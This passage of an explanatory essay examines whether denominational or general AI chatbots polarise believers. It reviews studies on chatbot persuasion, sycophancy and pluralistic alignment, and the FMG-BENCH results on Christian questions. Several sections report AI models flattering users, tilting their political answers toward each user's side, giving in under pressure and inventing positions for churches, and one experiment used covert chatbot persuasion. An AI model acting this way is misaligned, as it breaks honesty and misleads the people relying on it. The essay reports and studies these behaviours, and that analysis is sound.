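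The model also assumes that everyone moves by the same fraction, that nobody resists, and that the effects never wear off. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, at least in politics.

### How far do chatbots move people?

The best check on the 10% step is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

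Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a five-point scale, those shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. The effects differed mainly because people with the covert version rarely talked about anything related to basic income. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of them never had a conversation that mentioned it.

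In the model's terms, if the average participant started two or three points from the end of the scale that the chatbot argued for, the open conversation moved people roughly 16–25% of the way there, and eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them about 2%. A 10% step is therefore reasonable for a conversation about the disputed subject itself, but far too large for two months of casual use. With a 2% step, assistants at −4 and +4 would widen the gap from 4 to only about 4.7 after ten eight-week rounds, or a year and a half.

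A church's assistant probably falls somewhere between these cases. People open a Baptist chatbot to ask about religion, so the subject doesn't have to come up by accident. In a smaller test that is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favored it or gave both sides. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

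But the researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, whereas many believers learned their views on baptism as children and have repeated them in public ever since. The chatbots also argued against people's opinions, while a denominational assistant mostly argues for what its users already accept, so it has less scope to change their views.

A shared assistant may not bring people together either. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six ordinary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals that other citizens had already debated in "deliberative polls", while a control group talked about travel. In the polls, participants had debated in small groups, with balanced briefing materials and experts to question, and the average gap between Democrats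 and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the conversations with models, the gap grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, but not significantly more than in the control group.

This counts against the first row of the table. People of both parties used each of the six models, and the parties didn't converge. Ten minutes may be too short. Or a general chatbot may have no fixed position at 0 because it follows each user's lead, in which case the last row describes it better than the first.

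### Do people choose a model that suits them?

To some extent, people choose AI systems along political lines. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose one to help them answer questions for money. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later task that paid for accuracy. Overtly partisan chatbots also exist. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings tested two of them alongside five mainstream ones and found their performance uneven.

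Törnberg and colleagues worry that if each company trains its model on feedback from its own users, a small difference between audiences could make the models diverge, which would sort the audiences further. They call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". To test whether different feedback makes models diverge, they made two copies of each of three open models. They trained one copy on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other on the reverse. On 160 new questions where the parties differ sharply, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B.

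Some of those differences must be chance, and the researchers trained no pairs on identical feedback to measure how many. But in all 15 runs the "Democratic" copy gave the more Democratic answers on average, so the direction isn't chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because Qwen and Mistral diverged on only 3–4% of questions with gentler training. The simulated users also always preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party, so their feedback lacked the disagreement within each party that real feedback would contain.

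Denominational assistants could in theory diverge faster than this, because nearly all of a Baptist assistant's users are Baptists. But this would happen only if the developer trained on their feedback, and church products mostly rely on prompts, libraries and selected texts, which don't change with the users. A company that does train on feedback can pool it across audiences. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the divergence from 32% to 4%. However, a Baptist assistant trained on everyone's preferences would soon stop being Baptist, so it makes more sense for churches to pool feedback on tone and general helpfulness and keep feedback on doctrine separate.

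Researchers disagree about whether people want a model that agrees with them. *AI’s Political Architecture*, a post on research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer into how Americans perceive political bias in AI, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents didn't seem to want sycophantic AI that keeps them in echo chambers. But in the experiments Rathje, Ye and colleagues describe in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged them. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the others as highly biased. The findings may conflict because people sincerely say they want an unbiased model, but judge whether a model is unbiased by how often it agrees with them.

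### What happens when the model agrees?

Models have adjusted to their users' politics for years. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 whether the user was on the left or the right, then asked factual questions about politicians and news outlets. Users got more positive statements about figures on their own side. Some answers also included or omitted particular facts depending on the user's side, so people can lose a shared reference point even when they all use the same product.

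Newer models still shift their political answers towards the user's views. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had language models generate pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics, selected 56 pairs, and asked 21 models how far they agreed with each statement. They repeated the questions with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. Across 47,376 responses, every model moved towards the user's side. With no information about the user, all but one model leaned left, but most of those moved to the right of centre for a right-wing user. The models shifted most on the economy and security, and least on democratic institutions and corruption.

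*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that one sentence about the user can change a model's political answers. With no information about the user, six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of questions. When the user began "As a conservative Republican", this fell to between 14% and 43%. A progressive introduction changed very little, possibly because models already treat people who ask such questions as progressive. If so, the secular default in religious answers may also partly reflect a guess about the user, though the study did not include questions about religion.

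Models differ in how readily they tailor their answers to users. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), most systems became more accommodating as users revealed more about themselves. On abortion, though, Claude stayed at the midpoint through three of the user's four statements, and Grok argued against strongly liberal users.

These researchers all tested models, not people, and their results need some adapting to apply to religion. When a Catholic asks whether to have the baby baptised, the Catholic answer is the right one for her, and a Baptist should get a different one. The problem arises if the assistant gives, as its own opinion, that infant baptism is valid when she asks and that it isn't when her Baptist son-in-law does. It can truthfully tell each of them what their church teaches, but it can't truthfully tell them both that they're right.

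A model can tailor its answers to people's views even when they haven't declared them. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, report a study in which researchers from MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people. According to Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, each person sent about 90 queries on average, and the researchers compared five models with and without this history. Four of the five were more agreeable with it. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected users' political views more only when they could infer those views correctly. Users said the models' inferences were correct about half the time.

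The study had a small sample of 38 people and measured the models' answers, not changes in the users' beliefs. It still bears directly on tailoring, because a denominational assistant starts with information about a user's outlook that a general chatbot has to infer.

Rathje and colleagues measured how sycophantic chatbots affect people in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which either validated their views, questioned them or had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics. Sycophantic conversations made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did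 the opposite.

The third experiment matters most for churches. The researchers separated validation (telling people they are right) from one-sided facts. People enjoyed the validation, but it was the one-sided facts that made their opinions more extreme, so a developer can't solve the problem by removing the flattery. An assistant whose library contains only Baptist books might still supply one-sided facts even if it never complimented anybody. It would do less harm if the library also held the best Catholic case for infant baptism, in Catholics' own words.

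Agreement can also make personal quarrels worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. This result should apply to religious disputes better than the political results do, because many religious disputes are also family disputes. If the woman tells a chatbot that she plans to have the baby baptised in secret, it should ask how the parents will feel when they find out.

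### Can distance grow while hostility falls?

One large study suggests that tailoring can deepen polarisation. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments in r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They measured the change from the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how closely its wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

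After the release, comments by liberal authors moved about 0.003 to the left and comments by conservative authors about 0.003 to the right. Hostility fell by about 0.004 on both sides, and toxicity by about 0.002.

These changes are tiny. Average toxicity was 0.173, so it fell by only about 1%. Wang and colleagues call the shift in opinion substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, and they equate the fall in toxicity with moving a typical comment down to the 20th percentile. A 1% change can move a comment that far only if most comments have nearly the same score.

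The researchers think sycophancy explains the pattern. People mostly reply to their own side, and replies that look machine-written lean towards the post they answer and are more polite. The evidence for this is weak and depends on an AI detector. The researchers counted the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though three-quarters of the months studied came before ChatGPT's release. A US election also took place three weeks before the release. When the researchers moved the assumed release date, they found no similar shift in opinion, but hostility might have fallen anyway after the campaign.

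Wang and colleagues note that they measured what people posted, not what they believed. Their results are better evidence of what could happen in churches than of how large the effect would be. A Catholic assistant and a Baptist assistant could make their users' disagreement about baptism both sharper and more courteous. That would be a mixed result in politics, but many churches would welcome it.

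### The case for separate assistants

Religious communities are already divided by tradition. The son-in-law attends a Baptist church, hears Baptist sermons and probably owns a Baptist study Bible. A Baptist assistant would change little if it replaced the study Bible, but if it replaced ChatGPT, which his mother-in-law also uses, the two would lose a shared source. One general chatbot now receives millions of questions about Christianity every week, which suggests that this loss could be real. However, a shared chatbot gives them little common ground if it agrees with each of them in turn.

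Some tailoring could even hold a mixed community together. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) simulates 2,000 users with fixed opinions, spread over 20 online groups. Each user repeatedly looks at ten fellow members and moves to a random other group if no more than one of the ten agrees with them. In an evenly mixed group, this happens by chance only about 1% of the time. But each departure makes the group slightly more uniform, which drives out more of the minority, and the groups end up almost completely segregated. When Törnberg added a filter that showed users more like-minded people, users stayed and the groups remained mixed.

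This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the filter guarantees that two of the ten people agree with the user, the user can never meet the condition for leaving. A simulation with fixed opinions also can't show whether the filter would make anyone more extreme. Törnberg checked part of the mechanism against data from a men's rights forum. Of the users whose language was furthest from the forum's norm, 20.0% left within six months, compared with 13.5% of those closest to it. They may have left for other reasons, but people who rarely hear their own view seem more likely to leave.

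The lesson for a developer would be that a general Christian assistant should give Baptist answers to Baptists who want them. Otherwise, they may leave for an assistant at +4, as in the fifth row of the table. This supports tailoring within a shared system more than it supports separate systems.

Believers may also feel alienated by a general model but keep using it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT after some had read that its training data favored the other party. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had read this. A Baptist who considers ChatGPT secular may likewise ignore what it tells him about Catholics, even if it is accurate. However, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study in which people rated models' political answers, concludes that developers can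 build models that keep broad trust among people who disagree. If the same is true of religion, alienation is a reason to improve the general model before replacing it.

The most attractive argument for separate assistants is that an assistant people trust can teach them their own tradition's reasons for tolerance. Baptists have argued for religious liberty since the 17th century, and the Catholic Church endorsed it at the Second Vatican Council. The son-in-law might dismiss a general chatbot that told him to respect other people's choices, but he might listen to a Baptist one that told him early Baptists went to prison for the principle that nobody should force another person's conscience.

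Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, doubts that such products will ever do this. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, he explains why he declined to help train a conservative chatbot. He compares it to Gloo's and calls both "a machine built to tell you what you already think". He wants a tool that helps him find out when he is wrong, which he says people used to call education, or discipleship. He is right about the commercial incentive, given how much people in the experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots. But he treats a person's opinions and their church's teaching as the same thing. A Baptist assistant that follows its church's statement of doctrine can correct a Baptist, who may accept the correction more readily than one from an outsider.

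The closest test of a trusted voice is an experiment by Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In it, 1,983 American partisans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarisation as the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, one from their own party that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, and one from the other party that agreed reduced it by 5.3. Neither changed people's opinions on the issue, and both reductions had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

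The chatbot from people's own party narrowed the gap mainly by making them like that party less. Their warmth towards the other side hardly rose. This is awkward for the argument, because no church will pay for an assistant that reduces hostility by making its members less fond of the church. Still, Kim and colleagues' chatbots disagreed about policy and didn't offer the party's own reasons for respecting its opponents. A Baptist assistant would be offering such reasons when it talked about liberty of conscience. None of these experiments measured how members of a denomination saw other churches after using their own church's assistant, so for now this argument is only a plausible hope.

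There is better evidence for letting outsiders talk to a tailored assistant. Lira Luttges and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans spend ten minutes asking a bot representing the other party about its views on the environment. Afterwards, people estimated the other party's opinions more accurately, and their warmth towards it rose by 4.3 points out of 100. In a further experiment on immigration, 67% of those who had talked to such a bot chose a conversation with a real opponent over three minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 61% of a control group that had discussed cats and dogs.

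The bots helped even though they were more extreme than real partisans, because many participants had imagined something worse. Democrats, for example, had thought Republicans were far more hostile to green products than they are, and the Republican bot was closer to the truth. Most of the warmth faded within a week. People who already understand the other side would learn less from a bot like this, as a Maliki scholar would from a crude Hanbali bot, and an exaggerated one might mislead them.

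The woman in the example could benefit, though. She may believe that Baptists refuse to baptise babies because they don't care about their children's souls. If she asked her son-in-law's Baptist assistant, she would learn that they think faith has to be the child's own, and that many of their churches hold a service to dedicate babies to God. She could find this out without an argument at the dinner table, but only if the assistant is open to people who aren't Baptists.

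## How can one system represent several traditions at once?

The woman in the last example had to borrow her son-in-law's assistant to hear the Baptist side. A single system could instead represent both churches' answers. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) provides a good test case. A user's Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as an infant was real, and the user wants to explain the disagreement to both.

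If the user is a granddaughter who belongs to neither church, "yes" and "no" won't help her much. Her boyfriend's church considers his baptism valid and her grandmother's church doesn't, but her grandmother can still consider him a Christian, because Baptists don't generally believe that baptism saves anyone. Most Baptist churches wouldn't recognise his baptism, although the Catholic Church would normally recognise her grandmother's.

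### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways for one model to represent many views.

**Overton pluralism** means showing all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, the window is:

*W*(*x*) = {*y* : *y* is a reasonable answer to *x*}

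An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*), meaning it gives every answer in the window and no others. The granddaughter would get the Catholic and Baptist views, and probably the Lutheran and Reformed ones too, because those churches baptise babies for somewhat different reasons.

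**Steerable pluralism** means adopting a named perspective on request. The model receives the question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as "Baptist", and its answer *M*(*x*, *a*) has to follow faithfully from that attribute. The granddaughter could ask for the Baptist account, then for the Catholic one. Sorensen and colleagues add that if the attribute is a group of people, its members may still disagree. Some Baptist churches would admit the boyfriend as a member without baptising him again, so the Baptist answer should include more than one view.

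**Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the proportions found in a population *G*:

*P*(*M* answers *y* to *x*) = *P*(a member of *G* answers *y* to *x*)

If 60% of *G* think the baptism was real, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time. This is useful to a researcher predicting survey results, but it hardly helps the granddaughter, who might get "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday. The result also depends largely on the choice of *G*. Most Christians worldwide belong to churches that baptise babies, so a model matched to all Christians would usually answer "yes", while one matched to Baptists would usually answer "no".

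Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism, because an Overton-pluralistic model mentions a rare view every time, while a distributional one gives it only rarely.

A model could instead first ask which tradition the user follows. That works well for a Maliki who wants to know his school's ruling, but here the question already names two traditions, and the granddaughter's beliefs make little difference. Asking what she needs the answer for would be more useful. If the boyfriend wants to join the grandmother's church, he needs to know that congregation's rule about membership. If everyone just wants a peaceful dinner, it is enough to explain what each side means by "real". Replying to a question takes the user time, so the model should ask one only if her reply would change the answer.

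### How plural are ordinary models?

Models have to be made pluralistic deliberately. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant has usually made models' answers less like the population's, at least among models from 2024 and earlier. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after this training. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between a model's answers and people's answers to the same survey questions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It barely changed for GPT-3 (0.40 to 0.42), and on a personality questionnaire GPT-3's answers moved closer to people's.

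A model that picks the same option every time in a survey can still explain several views in prose. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models' written answers in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. About 1,200 Americans, chosen to represent the country, rated eight models' answers to 60 questions. The researchers grouped people's opinions into clusters and scored each model by the share of clusters its answers represented. The average scores ran from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 highest. The test doesn't cover religious doctrine specifically, but it suggests that a typical answer leaves most groups feeling unrepresented. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on human preferences systematically favor certain positions on subjective questions.

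An answer can also sound fair without covering much. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites Poole-Dayan and colleagues' finding that coverage has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. For example, "Baptism means different things to different people" wouldn't offend the grandmother or the boyfriend, but it doesn't explain either of their views.

### How Modular Pluralism works

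*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can provide all three forms by combining one large general model with several small ones, each fine-tuned on a community's texts. The main experiments represented political communities with six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. For the baptism question, a developer would need at least a Baptist model and a Catholic one.

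The user's question first goes to every small model, and each writes a comment on it. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, it reads all the comments and summarises them in one answer. The granddaughter gets a single text that covers both churches.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the attribute the user named, then writes an answer based on it. If she asks for the Baptist view, it should pick the Baptist model's comment.
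- For distributional pluralism, it answers the question once for each comment and records the probability it gives to each possible answer. The software then mixes those probabilities.

The formula for the mixture is:

*d* = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the set of probabilities the large model gives after reading community *i*'s comment, and *w*ᵢ is that community's weight, such as its share of the population. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the large model gives "real" a probability of 98% after reading the Catholic comment and 6% after reading the Baptist one. In a town that is 80% Catholic and 20% Baptist, the mixture's probability for "real" is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 80%. With equal weights, it is 52%.

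The large model can be a commercial one that the developer can't retrain, although the third mode needs access to that model's probabilities. If the system leaves out a community, the developer can add another small model for it without changing the rest.

Feng and colleagues compared the system with the large model alone, with the large model told to reflect diverse values, and with a version that consulted only the most suitable small model. These are the results for ChatGPT, taking the best version of each method:

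| Test | Best alternative | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a situation by a named value (% right) | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| Answering a survey as a member of a group (% right) | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Same, political parties only | 48.5 | 54.0 |
| Same, religions only | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Distance from national survey answers (lower is better) | 0.335 | 0.274 |

The gain was 5.5 points for parties but only 1.3 for religions, as one would expect if the small models mostly contain information about politics. Baptist and Catholic models might help more with religion, but nobody has shown this.

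For Overton pluralism, the researchers counted how many of the values on a reference list appeared in the answer. The system covered only about 29% of the list, a relative gain of 50% over ChatGPT's best alternative. Coverage rose to 38% when the researchers added small models trained on the cultures of different continents, so the choice of communities matters a good deal.

The summary also loses material. Feng and colleagues used another model to check whether each community's comment appeared in the final answer. On average, it found only 51.2% of them, though it may have missed some loose paraphrases. If the Baptist and Catholic comments each had a 51.2% chance of appearing, independently of each other, both would appear in only about 26% of answers. About a third of the sentences in the final answers came from none of the comments. For a question about two named churches, a developer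 should therefore make the large model include both comments, or show them to the user unedited.

### Newer methods

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and sort the methods by where information about people's views enters the system. Some methods change the input, for example by retrieving group members' judgements about similar questions. Others train the model on different groups' feedback or on whole distributions of survey answers, so that it doesn't learn only the average. A third kind combines several outputs, as Modular Pluralism does.

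Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single small model to give several perspectives without any community models. Each training example pairs a situation with a reference list of perspectives. The model writes a group of answers, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the score is:

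α × (reference views matched ÷ all reference views) + β × (distinct views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer)

The first part rewards coverage, the second penalises repetition, and α and β set their weights. The software matches each view in the answer to at most one view on the list, so rewording the Catholic position doesn't earn double credit. After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 out of 100 for coverage, compared with 27.2 when the researchers only told it to give several perspectives. It also beat a version of Modular Pluralism by 19.1% in relative terms. The method is therefore attractive for a small organisation, which would only have to run one cheap model.

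The score has a serious gap, however, because it doesn't penalise invented views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring two things together:

Coverage = views both given and held ÷ views held

Validity = views both given and held ÷ views given

Suppose people hold five views on infant baptism and a model lists all five, along with five that nobody holds. Its coverage is 100% because it included every real view, but its validity is only 50% because half the views it listed are not real. Fu and colleagues' scoring rule would still give it full marks as long as the ten views were distinct. Models also wrote the perspectives in their reference lists, and people reviewed them afterwards, so the lists are weaker evidence of what people think than the phrase "human perspectives" suggests.

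Steering needs a similar check, because a model can respond strongly to a label and still be wrong. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the model with survey data from the group, before and after it receives the label:

Gain = distance from the group without the label − distance from the group with the label

In an invented example, 70% of the Baptists in a survey think infant baptism isn't a real baptism. A model gives that answer 40% of the time when the prompt names no tradition, and 100% of the time when told to answer as a Baptist. Both rates are 30 points away from the survey result, so the instruction changed the model's answers a lot without making them more accurate.

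A model can match a population well overall and still make even worse errors about the groups within it. In an example from the survey, two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two rates. It still matches the whole population perfectly, because the average is 50% either way. A system that gave Catholics Baptist answers and Baptists Catholic ones could match the population equally well if the two groups were the same size.

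Most of the research doesn't address the granddaughter's problem. Of the 70 works, 29 specify both a form of pluralism and the people whose views count. Some of these cover several combinations, so there are 38 entries in total: 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. All four Overton entries use a whole population as the reference. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work on the range of views within a country or subgroup, but a divided religious community needs that range represented. For example, a Baptist who asks about infant baptism may want all the positions that Baptists consider defensible, without the ones that only Catholics hold.

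### Can an interface undo the work?

A system can collect several views and still deliver them in one voice. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that this flattens the views again, because users receive a finished answer from what looks like a single authority. They propose showing several personas on the screen at once. The granddaughter might see a Baptist column and a Catholic column and question each separately.

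Unlike a summary, separate columns keep one view from crowding out the other. The low survival rate of comments in Modular Pluralism supports this worry about summaries. But the case for personas rests on related research, such as studies of chatbots that ask students probing questions, and Ghosh and colleagues say they report no new experiment. A "Baptist" persona may repeat outsiders' stereotypes of Baptists, and two columns can make any disagreement look evenly balanced. They also cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so a badly chosen set of personas could be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot.

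The views can also disappear as a conversation goes on. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can look pluralistic across the whole population and still give in to each individual user. They report that two leading models did this under pressure. Suppose the grandmother reads the two accounts and types, "But that isn't really baptism, is it?" If the model then drops the Catholic view, she is left with a one-sided answer, and so is a Catholic who gets it to drop the other view. Testing only the model's first reply would miss this change.

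Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer a single view. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the usual ways of deploying a model favor one coherent set of answers because it is easier to scale and use. Disagreement tends to disappear from the answers unless an institution commits to preserving it.

### Testing comparison on Christian questions

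Chao, who works at Fide AI, an institute that evaluates AI for religious use, tested whether telling models to compare perspectives improves their answers. The test, FMG-BENCH, has 120 scenarios and is based on theological triage, which ranks doctrines by importance. Albert Mohler, a Southern Baptist seminary president, popularised the idea in 2004. Primary doctrines, such as the Trinity, mark the boundary of Christianity. Secondary doctrines, such as baptism, divide churches. Members of the same church can differ on tertiary doctrines, such as the order of events at the end of the world. Chao adds a fourth category for pastoral cases, such as abuse or thoughts of suicide, where the person's safety comes first.

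Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered under four conditions. The bare model had no special instructions. The guided default told it to reason openly, cite only what it could support, respect the user's freedom to decide, and refer people to human help when necessary. The third condition added the user's tradition or preferences, and the fourth also told the model to point out real disagreement among faithful Christians. Three smaller models judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

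| Condition | Primary doctrine | Secondary doctrine | Tertiary doctrine | Pastoral cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 84.52 | 88.71 | 90.07 | 85.72 |
| Guided default | 88.03 | 91.35 | 91.69 | 92.34 |
| With preferences | 88.07 | 91.77 | 91.05 | 91.50 |
| With comparison | 84.80 | 90.91 | 90.96 | 88.59 |

On secondary doctrine, comparison scores higher than the bare model but lower than the guided default. On primary doctrine and pastoral cases, it scores more than three points below the guided default. Chao concludes that developers should use comparison selectively and says it is strongest on secondary doctrine. Comparison does come closest to the guided default there, but its gain over the bare model is larger on pastoral cases (2.87 points, compared with 2.20 on secondary doctrine).

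Measuring the comparison condition against the bare model also overstates the effect of the comparison instruction, because this fourth condition includes everything in the third, the guided default. Adding the instruction to the guided default lowered the score on all four types of question, by 0.09 points on tertiary doctrine, 0.86 on secondary doctrine, 2.91 on pastoral cases and 3.27 on primary doctrine. The guided default may already produce a decent comparison when the user asks for one. On the 44 scenarios that explicitly call for comparing traditions, it scored 92.00, about the same as the comparison condition's 91.58.

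The losses come mainly from the weaker models. When told to compare, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite lost 8.5 points overall and Mistral Large lost 5.2. Among the four models with the highest bare scores, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.83. The instruction would probably not lower the best current models' scores much either, but a church that runs a small, cheap model should be careful about using that instruction.

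In the comparison condition, the judges found 54 answers that credited a council, theologian or denomination with a position it never held. This common failure is especially serious for the granddaughter, who will make things worse if she repeats an invented Baptist statement to her grandmother. A model that compares churches should work from each church's own documents and quote them.

The size of all these effects is uncertain because no human has checked the scores. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian, an Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor and a Pentecostal chaplain. On a sample of the scenarios, these simulated reviewers nearly always gave lower scores than the judges. The average gap was 6.5 points for the bare model, 9.0 for the guided default and 12.3 for comparison. Subtracting these gaps from the overall averages gives about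 80.6, 82.1 and 76.7. This is only a rough correction, but it puts comparison below the bare model and cuts the guided default's lead over the bare model from 4.0 points to 1.5. The reviewers may be no more reliable than the judges, because GPT-5.4 played all of them and was also one of the models under test, and a smaller version of it was one of the judges.

### Does listing views make them look optional?

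Many believers will object that a list of views presents their own as one option among several. The Catholic Church doesn't present its teaching on baptism that way, and a Baptist who refuses to recognise infant baptism believes he is obeying a command of Christ. When a model sets the two positions side by side, the layout suggests that the reader may choose between them, whatever the wording. The same objection applies to the earlier Catholic case about assisted dying, where the Church regards the matter as closed.

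One reply is that a model can report a teaching without endorsing the view that all teachings are equal. "The Catholic Church teaches that his baptism was valid" is true even if Baptists are right about baptism. The model can also report how strongly each side holds its view and what follows from it. To represent both churches accurately, it should tell the granddaughter that the Catholic Church forbids a second baptism and that her grandmother sees baptism as a matter of obedience.

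FMG-BENCH counts an answer as relativising if it treats a core Christian claim as one of many equally valid options. The judges found 54 such answers from the bare model, 38 under the guided default and 43 with comparison. The failure was therefore rarer in the comparison condition than in the bare model, although Chao writes that it spikes there. The simulated reviewers flagged 98 more cases the judges had missed, so the counts are probably too low. Still, they suggest that models relativise doctrine even when nobody asks them to compare anything, and that careful instructions can reduce this.

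The reply has a limit when it comes to core claims. A model that reports the Trinity as "what Christians teach" is accurate, but by FMG-BENCH's standard it should not treat such claims as optional, and a convinced Christian may well agree. A Muslim would object to a model that affirmed the Trinity, so a public chatbot has a good reason to attribute such claims, while a church's own assistant can simply affirm them. The granddaughter has asked about two churches, so she needs either kind of assistant to say which church teaches what.

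### Who decides which views are reasonable?

An Overton-pluralistic model can be fair only if the set of answers it treats as reasonable is chosen fairly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, and keeping those that enough people support or regard as reasonable. They also mention using experts or top-down rules, such as safety limits. Each method gives someone power over which answers are included. A threshold of 5% support among Christians would exclude the view of Quakers and the Salvation Army, who don't practise water baptism and make up far less than 1% of Christians. If the experts are Catholic theologians, the Baptist view may appear only as an error.

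Steering also requires someone to decide which perspectives a user may request. The developer of a single-answer model has in effect made that decision too, by allowing only one view, usually without telling anyone. If a developer publishes its rule for including views, the Quakers can at least dispute it.

Too wide a window of views can also mislead readers. If a model lists a fringe view next to one that nearly every scholar accepts, readers may think the two have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they note that models are poor at this. Some questions in a religious dispute have factual answers, such as whether Baptists baptize by immersion or sprinkling, and the model should give those answers.

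Wu and Bodhwani propose a better way to build the window for a divided community. Researchers would put the same question to several well-sampled groups, collect their views, and record which views each group considers relevant or defensible, including any disagreement. Baptists would decide which views belong in the Baptist range, so no view would be included because of a stereotype. The granddaughter's question would need only two such ranges. This method puts the decision closer to the people whose views are at stake, although it costs much more than asking a model for a list and doesn't settle who counts as a Baptist.

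### Do numbers bury small groups?

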